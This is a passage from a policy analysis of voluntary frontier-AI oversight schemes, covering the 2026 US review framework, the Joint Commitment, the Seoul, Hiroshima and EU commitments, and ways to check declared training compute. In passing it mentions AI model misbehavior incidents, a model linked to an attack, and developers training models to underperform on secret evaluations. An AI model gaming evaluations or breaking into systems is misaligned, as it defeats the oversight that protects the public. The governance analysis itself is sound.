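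According to the order, its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This does not limit the government's powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an export-control power against Anthropic. Within ninety minutes, the company had suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework's text. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

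A company deciding whether to submit its next model will remember those ninety minutes. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary framework with wide participation could become a standard that companies feel they have to meet. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That is too strong if it means that developers need permission to release a model, because the order doesn't require it. The phrase more accurately describes the pressure on the few companies that officials have in mind.

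### Which models the framework covers

On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was complete. The next day, officials discussed it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The officials did not publish the framework, so outsiders know its scope only from people familiar with those discussions.

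The framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks, according to the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds the condition that the model presents a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

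It is also unclear whether the standard changes as models improve. The order calls for a threshold, which suggests a fixed score, but "state-of-the-art" suggests a comparison with the best current models. Under a relative standard, a model could fall out of scope merely because a rival's model had improved. A compute threshold tied to the largest training run has the same weakness.

Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have to work with the administration, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not. They also expected developers and the White House to interpret the definition differently. In a voluntary scheme, the developer's interpretation comes first, because a company that thinks its model doesn't meet the definition can release it without review.

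Of the three invented developers, only Alder would be in scope, assuming it is American. Birch is exempt because it publishes its parameters, and Cedar would be out of scope because a cyber benchmark would not detect the biological danger of its model. This narrow scope fits the order, which Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety in general.

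The review also comes late in development, since officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early versions. During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments where even the developer's staff would have limited access, which would restrict internal use for up to a month. But the access period is counted back from a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for itself, like the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, may never be reviewed.

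### The exemption for open-weight models

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption for open-weight models came with the framework in August and covers both American and Chinese models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that White House officials told the leading American companies about the Chinese exemption at the meeting on 4 August. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) said that open models were excluded "at least for now".

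The White House did not answer CNN's request for comment, and the available reasons come from officials' general remarks and from journalists. In an agency report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, journalists inferred that the administration wanted to keep the United States competitive with China. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at the time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also defended a flexible framework, arguing that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open-weight models help security. Mistral, a French developer of such models, says companies can use them to build cyber defences suited to their own needs.

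Critics object to the framework's exemption for open-weight models. Nolan notes that Washington worries most about open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three Chinese developers whose models come close to the American frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, though his company competes with the exempt developers. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objects that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

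It is also unclear whether open-weight developers benefit. They face fewer obstacles, which could help them catch up. But customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

The exemption is easier to defend for Chinese models than for American ones. A Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA, and Ropes & Gray expects that even developers in friendly countries may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency. American officials can also download and test an open-weight model the day it is released, although by then attackers can download it too.

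Review before release is feasible for an American developer's open model, and more valuable than for a closed one. Anthropic could cut off access to its closed models in ninety minutes. Nobody can cut off access to a model once people have downloaded its parameters, so the weeks before publication are the last chance to find a serious danger and act on it. A drafter who wants to encourage open models could shorten the review or promise a quick answer, but exempting open models entirely would remove the review where a mistake is hardest to undo.

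### What secrecy does to a scope clause

Officials have withheld the scope. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself, including its procedures and terms of participation, is unclassified, but the administration has chosen not to release it.

The classified part makes it hard for a developer to know in advance whether the framework covers its model. Suppose a young company trains a closed model that scores just behind the leaders on public hacking tests. It cannot compare the result with the government's threshold, and it was not at the meeting in August. It must either guess or ask the government, which means discussing an unreleased product with an intelligence agency on terms it may not have seen. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the benchmarks as a process against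 which industry may assess its models. A company that asks should therefore get an answer, but only once it has a model to test.

A developer also has little chance to contest the definition. Ropes & Gray point out that classified criteria do not go through the public comment that normally accompanies federal standards. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If the NSA lowered its threshold, companies outside the framework might not find out. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk because it knows the rule.

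According to Protect Democracy, independent testers also cannot tell whether the government's review looks for the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack, and excluded companies cannot find out why they are excluded. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that attended the preview, because they can prepare for rules that smaller competitors have never read.

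There is a reasonable case for withholding some of this. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the White House has defended keeping aspects of the evaluation secret. But this argument covers only the test tasks and perhaps the passing score. Disclosing that open-weight models are exempt, which official decides, or how long a decision takes would not help anyone cheat on the tests.

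A coalition of 28 organisations, led by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises a practical concern as well, comparing AI companies with banks, whose outside auditors must know what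 counts as a violation.

No public reply to the letter is known. A White House official gave the government's position on 3 August, telling Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The statement included no reason for the decision. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text.

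Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It has not asked for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even if it won everything it asked for, a developer still could not calculate whether its model qualifies.

A drafter who needs secret tests can reduce the damage by publishing the abilities that count, the types of model that are exempt, the body that decides and a deadline for its answer. A developer should also be able to ask for a second opinion from officials who are cleared to see the tests but did not make the first decision. A civilian body might be better placed to hear such requests. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, wants people to be able to see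 and question that work.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed a document that avoids these problems of definition by naming the companies it covers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, joined the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its text, which sets out four layers of control:

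1. Each company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". Alignment means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developer intends. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
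3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

This scope is in some respects wider than the review framework's. The first layer applies during training, so it should cover a prototype that the company never releases. It also covers biological and chemical dangers. Meta and Nvidia, which both develop open models, have signed, and the four layers make no exception for such models.

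| | Review framework, August 2026 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is covered | Closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, according to the press | The frontier models of six named companies |
| Can a company tell before training? | Not reliably | Yes, if it has signed |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | No stated exemption |
| What the company does | Gives officials access for up to 30 days | Sets up controls, audits and board oversight |
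| Who receives the results | Government officials | A committee of the company's own board |
| Is the text public? | No | Yes |

A list of names is the easiest scope clause to apply, and no developer can avoid coverage by disputing a benchmark score. But the list has to grow as new developers appear, and it does not include Microsoft, which attended the August meeting. It also doesn't define which of a signatory's models count as frontier models, so each company can decide for itself.

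The Joint Commitment also commits companies to very little disclosure to outsiders. Its reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes notice to the government that a training run is about to start. A company could follow all four without telling the public anything about its next model.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

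The September text had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It commits only to "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by that date.

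The dates make it possible to see whether a company has taken a step such as hiring an auditor, but not whether the auditor found anything, because no deadline requires the auditor to finish. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it is also unknown what would happen to a company that missed a date.

The auditors may be in place a month before the standards they are to check. Each company could write its own internal standards, so two auditors could approve companies that monitor their training runs very differently. The task force could prevent this by publishing a common minimum standard before 31 January, including a definition of the training runs the controls must cover.

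## Who takes part, and what happens when others stay out

A voluntary scheme applies only to developers that join it, so even a well-worded scope clause has no effect on a training run by a company that never signed. A company can also sign and then disclose very little, so a drafter assessing how well an existing scheme works should count its members and their disclosures separately.

### The Seoul commitments

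Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024. According to MLex (2025), four more joined in February 2025: Nvidia and Magic AI from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which ones have. The right-hand column below follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025.

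| Home country | Signatories | Had published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Two of the other eight had published more limited documents. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on phones and other devices. Mistral, Inflection, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies had published no comparable document.

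The twelve published frameworks are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them and found that a company that copied every peer's best practice would reach 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. Many of the median framework's commitments were so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

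### Reports under the Hiroshima framework

The G7 governments asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to monitor their Hiroshima code of conduct. Since February 2025, the OECD has invited organisations to answer a set of questions about how they manage the risks of AI, and it publishes the answers. Twenty organisations in seven countries had reported by its first analysis in 2025, according to its *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*. The total reached 25 by the end of that year.

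Version 2.0 followed in May 2026, with more tick-box questions and separate questions for companies that train models and those that build applications or only use AI. By 19 November, 35 organisations in nine countries had reported under it, according to the OECD list of submissions.

Almost all of the growth came from organisations outside the frontier. Nineteen of the 35 organisations had not reported in 2025. Ten of the newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro. No French organisation had reported the year before. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Only one newcomer, Cohere, has signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a South Korean preparatory school filed reports in both years.

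The OECD (2026) designed the new version to reach beyond large model developers, particularly to small and medium-sized firms. The 40 per cent rise in the number of reports has added a good deal of information about how ordinary businesses manage AI, but coverage of frontier training runs has hardly changed.

When version 2.0 launched, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, but fewer than half of them had filed reports by mid-November. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not, though Amazon had reported under the first version. They may still file, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. It first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but will now include any that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

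Membership is broad because the scope is broad. The Hiroshima code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", but the reporting framework defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, which includes spam filters. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports and found that they differed in what they described. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

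Such reports are hard to compare and harder to check. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safety measure worked. The OECD does not verify the reports before it publishes them. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, even though they had the staff to give more, and linked to their published policies instead. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

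### The EU code: signatures, a refusal and a partial signature

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The first list, in August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The large developers are still listed, and the companies no longer listed include small firms such as Accexible. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories have signed the whole code.

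Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to Outlook Business (2025), considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

xAI's choice is surprising if the amount of work is what keeps companies out. The safety chapter demands much more work than the other two. But the transparency chapter includes a form on which a developer records a model's training compute and describes its training data, and the copyright chapter concerns where that data came from. xAI accepted the expensive duties and declined the ones that would have it document its inputs. A drafter who wants notice of training runs is asking for information of the second kind, and should expect resistance even if the form is short.

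Both companies are still bound by the AI Act, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expected developers that did not sign to face closer scrutiny, which would make signing the practical choice for most companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. These incentives probably explain how the Commission collected 26 signatures within about three weeks of publishing a long and demanding text.

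The number of companies outside the code is harder to establish, but the Commission's requests for information give some indication. On 29 August 2026, its AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More companies received these requests than have signed the code.

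### Chinese developers

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot appear on none of these lists. They are apparently not eligible for the Hiroshima framework. Bogen and colleagues explain that an organisation must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. The Seoul commitments and the EU code are open to the three companies.

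In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. Like the Seoul text, these commitments cover testing for dangerous behaviour, security and some transparency.

DeepSeek therefore takes no part in the schemes that Western governments read about, but it has made commitments at home. A drafter may have more success proposing that two existing schemes exchange a few figures, such as the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP that each recorded in the past six months, than inviting signatures to a text written in Brussels or Washington. Both sides would have to count runs in the same way, but neither side's companies would have to join the other's scheme.

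### What companies disclosed after they signed

Sixteen companies made the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. In 2025, academic researchers turned the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored each company on the evidence of compliance it had published. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model parameters against theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

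A company with a zero here may still have protected its parameters. The researchers counted only public evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. But a customer or government without private access can't tell that company from a careless one. Companies could fix this by stating publicly that an outside body had checked their security, without describing the security itself.

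The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more closely related to training runs. Academic researchers score developers of large models on 100 indicators covering how a model was built, what it can do and how people use it. For the 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Chinese developers for the first time. They asked each company for a transparency report and, if it didn't send one, collected what information they could find themselves.

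The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall reflects a different group of companies and revised indicators, so the averages don't show how much each developer's disclosure changed. The scores by subject are more informative. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and the effects of their models after release. The first two are also on Belfield's list, and companies withheld them even for finished models, when they had less to lose by disclosing them.

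IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Yet xAI has published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and IBM has not. IBM and xAI have kept different promises, which a single ranking of responsible developers would hide. IBM also gives up less by being open, since it is not racing to train the largest model.

| Scheme | Who joined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 companies by July 2024 | Average score a little over half, on public evidence |
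| Seoul commitments | 20 companies by February 2025 | 12 safety frameworks by December 2025 |
| Hiroshima framework, version 2.0 | More than 50 pledges in May 2026 | 35 reports by November 2026, some from organisations that had not pledged |
| EU code | 21 full signatories and one partial, September 2026 | Mostly confidential filings to the AI Office |

### How absence does harm

A laboratory that stays out harms the members first. Suppose Alder, the large laboratory, publishes the start date and compute of each run, while a rival of the same size publishes nothing. The rival can time its own release for a week before Alder's, and Alder learns nothing in return. Alder's managers will eventually ask why they publish this information, and the easiest response is to make each notice vaguer.

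A government that relies on the notices may wrongly assume that they cover all the training taking place. Suppose members of a scheme carry out eight training runs in a year, each using 10^26 FLOP, while developers outside it carry out four runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP each. The scheme covers 8 of the 12 runs, or 67 per cent, but only 8 × 10^26 of the 20 × 10^26 FLOP used, or 40 per cent. It also misses the four largest runs.

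The secretariat can now either persuade one of the outside developers to join with its one large run, or lower its threshold and sign up four small developers that each train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

| | Runs covered | Share of runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 12 | 67% | 40% |
| One large outsider joins | 9 of 12 | 75% | 55% |
| Four small developers join instead | 12 of 16 | 75% | 41% |

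Both strategies raise coverage by count to 75 per cent. The second looks better in a press release because it adds four names, but a government learns almost nothing more from it about the largest projects. The 2026 expansion of the Hiroshima framework resembles the last row. A scheme for training runs should therefore publish its coverage by compute as well as by number of members, and give a range if it has to estimate the compute used outside the scheme.

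The last drawback concerns reputation. A company that signs hopes that customers, staff and officials will think better of it. But 8 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published no full safety framework by December 2025, so customers could not assume that a signatory had one, and the companies that had published one shared the credit with those that had not. Bogen and colleagues point to a related problem with the Hiroshima reports. If readers cannot tell which companies have better practices, those companies have less reason to report, and companies with weak practices may oppose changes that would make the reports easier to compare.

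### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry provides an older example of a voluntary programme. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared damage to their reputation and action by legislators. A few years later, their trade association started Responsible Care, a programme in which members promised to improve their environmental and safety management. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that did nothing.

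Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They adjusted for each factory's size, its type of work and how toxic its emissions were. Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly on average than non-members.

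Dirty companies may have joined to hide among cleaner ones. Or well-known companies may have joined because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and they may also have had older plants. In either case, the promise alone did not produce faster improvement. The study does not show that membership made companies worse, because companies chose to join and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the register did not record.

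King and Lenox could do this work only because the law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. There is no equivalent register of training runs, so researchers might be unable to find out if members of an AI scheme disclosed less than outsiders or trained more dangerous models. Disclosure is easier to check than pollution control in one respect, since anyone can see whether a company has filed a notice, but this doesn't show whether the notice is accurate or complete.

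### A model of a race with voluntary promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues are more hopeful in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most. In their model, developers race to be the first to build a powerful technology and win a large prize. A developer can work safely, which takes time and money, or cut corners, which is faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains.

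An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both cut corners, they are equally fast and each has an even chance of winning. A developer that cuts corners always beats a careful one, but has a 40 per cent chance of an accident that destroys the prize. The table gives one developer's average gain.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
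|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 60 | 30 |

Each developer earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners and earn 30 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful.

In a model by Han and colleagues, developers choose whether to join an agreement to work safely, and other members or an institution punish those who join and then break it. In the example, a penalty of 20 reduces the gain from cheating a careful partner from 60 to 40, below the 50 from keeping the promise. Each developer then does better by working carefully, as long as it expects the other to keep its word. In the model, such agreements led to good results for society across the races studied. Punishing everyone who took risks did worse in some of them, because it also held back useful work where the risk was small.

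The result depends on assumptions that existing AI schemes mostly fail to meet. Somebody has to notice broken promises, and the penalty has to be large enough to deter developers from breaking one. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the Joint Commitment, which has no legal force, with the fines the same companies face in the EU. The model also assumes broadly similar developers in a short race, but real ones differ in size, money and home government. Finally, it assumes that a developer gains by breaking its promise, which is more likely with a promise to work slowly than with a promise to fill in a form.

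King and Lenox's findings are more consistent with the Han model than they seem. Voluntary promises work in the model because there is a penalty for breaking them, and Responsible Care had no such penalty in its early years. The agreement in the model also binds developers only towards others that have agreed. A developer that stayed careful against a rival outside the agreement would earn nothing in the table. A scheme can do the same by making its heavier duties depend on who else has joined.

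### When a few leaders are enough

There is a serious case that a scheme does not need everyone to take part. When sixteen companies signed commitments in Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025. Within about two years, a practice that a few companies began in 2023 had also become law in two major markets. The EU code requires a safety framework that mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up, though its demands are more specific, as Soder and Prović note. California's SB 53 also requires a safety framework.

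Leading companies can also disclose incidents without waiting for a scheme. In September 2026, OpenAI published six previously undisclosed cases of misbehavior by its models and promised to report such incidents more systematically, including those that occur during development and harm nobody. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* also reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceX and Microsoft had backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. If OpenAI's reports are useful, its rivals will find it harder to justify publishing none.

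Leading developers can also set a norm of silence. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers became similarly reticent, which partly explains the low scores for training compute and data in the 2025 index. Safety policies spread more easily, perhaps because publishing one reveals little to rivals. But developers can copy the form of these policies without the substance, as the median score of 18 per cent suggests.

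Advance notice of training runs looks more like the compute figures than the safety policies. A few leading companies could make it normal to notify their home governments, since this has little downside for them, and a government that had received three good notices would know what to ask a fourth company for. They are less likely to make it normal to publish start dates while their closest rivals stay silent.

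### Changing the scope to bring others in

A drafter who wants more developers to join can change what the scheme covers, who sees the information, when the duties begin, or what members gain. Each change affects coverage differently.

The drafter can shrink the core category as a concession by raising the compute threshold or by shortening the notice. A higher threshold is sensible when developers with small runs are objecting to the scheme, but a shorter notice works better when the holdouts have the largest runs. In the example with twelve runs, raising the threshold to 2 × 10^26 FLOP would exempt all eight of the members' runs and leave only the four outside runs in scope. If two of the outside developers then joined, the scheme would cover 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent, of all the compute, less than before. The drafter could instead keep the threshold at 10^26 and reduce the notice to the expected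 dates and compute. If the same two developers then joined, coverage would rise to 14 ÷ 20, or 70 per cent.

Confidential filing addresses the fear of helping rivals. A developer sends its notice to a trusted recipient, and the public sees only totals, such as twelve runs with 2 × 10^27 FLOP between them. The drafter can keep the scope unchanged or even widen it, because a developer may answer privately a question it would refuse to answer publicly. But totals keep a developer's figures secret only when enough developers contribute to them. If a country has two frontier developers, each can subtract its own figure from the published total and learn the other's. The secretariat should therefore combine countries' figures or publish less often until at least four or five developers have filed. The public also loses most of the benefit of disclosure unless the scheme later publishes the full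 notices.

Which companies can join depends on who receives the disclosures. Alibaba will not tell the US Commerce Department about an unreleased model, and Anthropic will not tell a Chinese ministry about one. Both can in principle take part if each files with its own government and the governments agree on what they pass on.

Duties that begin once rivals join follow the logic of the Han model. The Paris Agreement on climate change had such a condition: it took effect only after at least 55 parties that produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had joined, so that early members did not act alone. In a scheme for training runs, every member could be asked for a two-line notice from the first day, and for the full eight-item notice once enough large rivals have joined.

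Copying the climate rule exactly would be a mistake. Governments had reasonable estimates of each country's emissions, but nobody knows the world total for training compute, so members could argue for months about whether the scheme had passed 55 per cent. A list of names is easier to apply, and the full notice could begin when, for example, four of six named developers have joined. All six might still wait for one another, or one might stay out to block the rest, so the condition should never require everybody, and the short notice should not depend on it at all. The text should also specify what happens if a member leaves. Runs already under full notice could stay under it until they finish.

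Legal and purchasing advantages can give developers a reason to join when they would otherwise see none. The EU code attracts developers because of the AI Act, and a government without such a law could use its purchasing power instead. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large companies count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a supplier's favour when awarding contracts, funding or partnerships. This would matter to Microsoft or Amazon, which sell a great deal to governments, but would matter very little to a Chinese developer that gives its models away.

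Such advantages also attract companies that want the label but have little to disclose. Bogen and colleagues observed that some small firms used their Hiroshima reports partly as advertising. Companies should therefore receive the advantage only while they file complete notices and correct them on time. If the advantage becomes large enough, the scheme is voluntary in little more than name. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code. A drafter who wants several governments to support a scheme should expect the same complaint.

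A purchasing advantage for members also creates a problem for developers whose models are too small to report. Cedar, the small biology company, has no run above a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so if only companies with covered runs can be members, it loses contracts to larger competitors. The scheme can avoid this by letting any developer file a yearly statement that it has carried out no covered runs and plans none. The statement takes minutes to write. If a company that filed one later turns out to have trained a very large model, the secretariat has a false statement on record, which it would not have if the company had never joined.

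## Checking what is declared and looking for what is not

A government would have to search very widely to confirm a company's statement that it has trained nothing above the threshold. A notice of a particular run is much easier to check because it specifies which chips the developer will use and for how long. Erben and colleagues therefore treat confirming the training compute that a developer has declared as a separate task from finding runs that nobody declared.

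Erben and colleagues consider a rough check of declared figures highly feasible, since EU law already lets the Commission request the numbers it needs. Cloud providers could supply a better check and already collect much of the data, but it is unclear whether regulators may demand that data, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues also list several sources of evidence for detecting undeclared runs. They expect comprehensive verification to remain infeasible without new laws or international agreements.

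*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division for agreements between rival states. It also splits the search for undeclared runs into accounting for the use of known data centres and looking for data centres that nobody has reported. Members of a voluntary scheme can help a great deal with their own data centres, but not with anyone else's.

### Comparing a developer's own figures

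The items in a notice can be checked against one another. The number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve (utilisation) and the length of the run give one estimate of training compute, and the 6 × N × D formula gives another. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both, and that a difference of more than a factor of ten be treated as evidence of non-compliance. In past comparisons, the two estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. The energy used during training can provide a third estimate.

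DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to try this. It reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips, which took 3.7 days to process each trillion, so the run lasted about 55 days. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 1.45 × 10^25 operations in that time, which implies a utilisation of 23 per cent. Language models usually train at between 20 and 60 per cent, so the reported figures are consistent. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found no evidence of under-reporting, although many people at the time thought the declared cost was suspiciously low.

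Part of their suspicion came from the model's performance. V3 clearly beat Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice as much compute to train. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and V3 would have been an obvious candidate. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better methods, so an unusual benchmark score is a good reason to question a developer but weak evidence that it underreported its compute.

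The public can seldom make such a comparison for the largest models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive systems. A trusted recipient could still make the comparison if developers gave it these figures in confidence under the scheme.

### When the cluster looks too large for the run

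Suppose Alder, the large closed laboratory from the earlier examples, declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its notice also mentions a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and a training period of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 35 per cent utilisation, the cluster could perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That estimate is 5.4 times the declared figure of 5 × 10^25 operations and well above a threshold of 10^26. The true utilisation is uncertain, but the cluster would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations even at 20 per cent, and 4.7 × 10^26 at 60 per cent. If the whole cluster worked on the run throughout, utilisation would have to be about 6 per cent to match the declared figure. The recipient should ask for an explanation.

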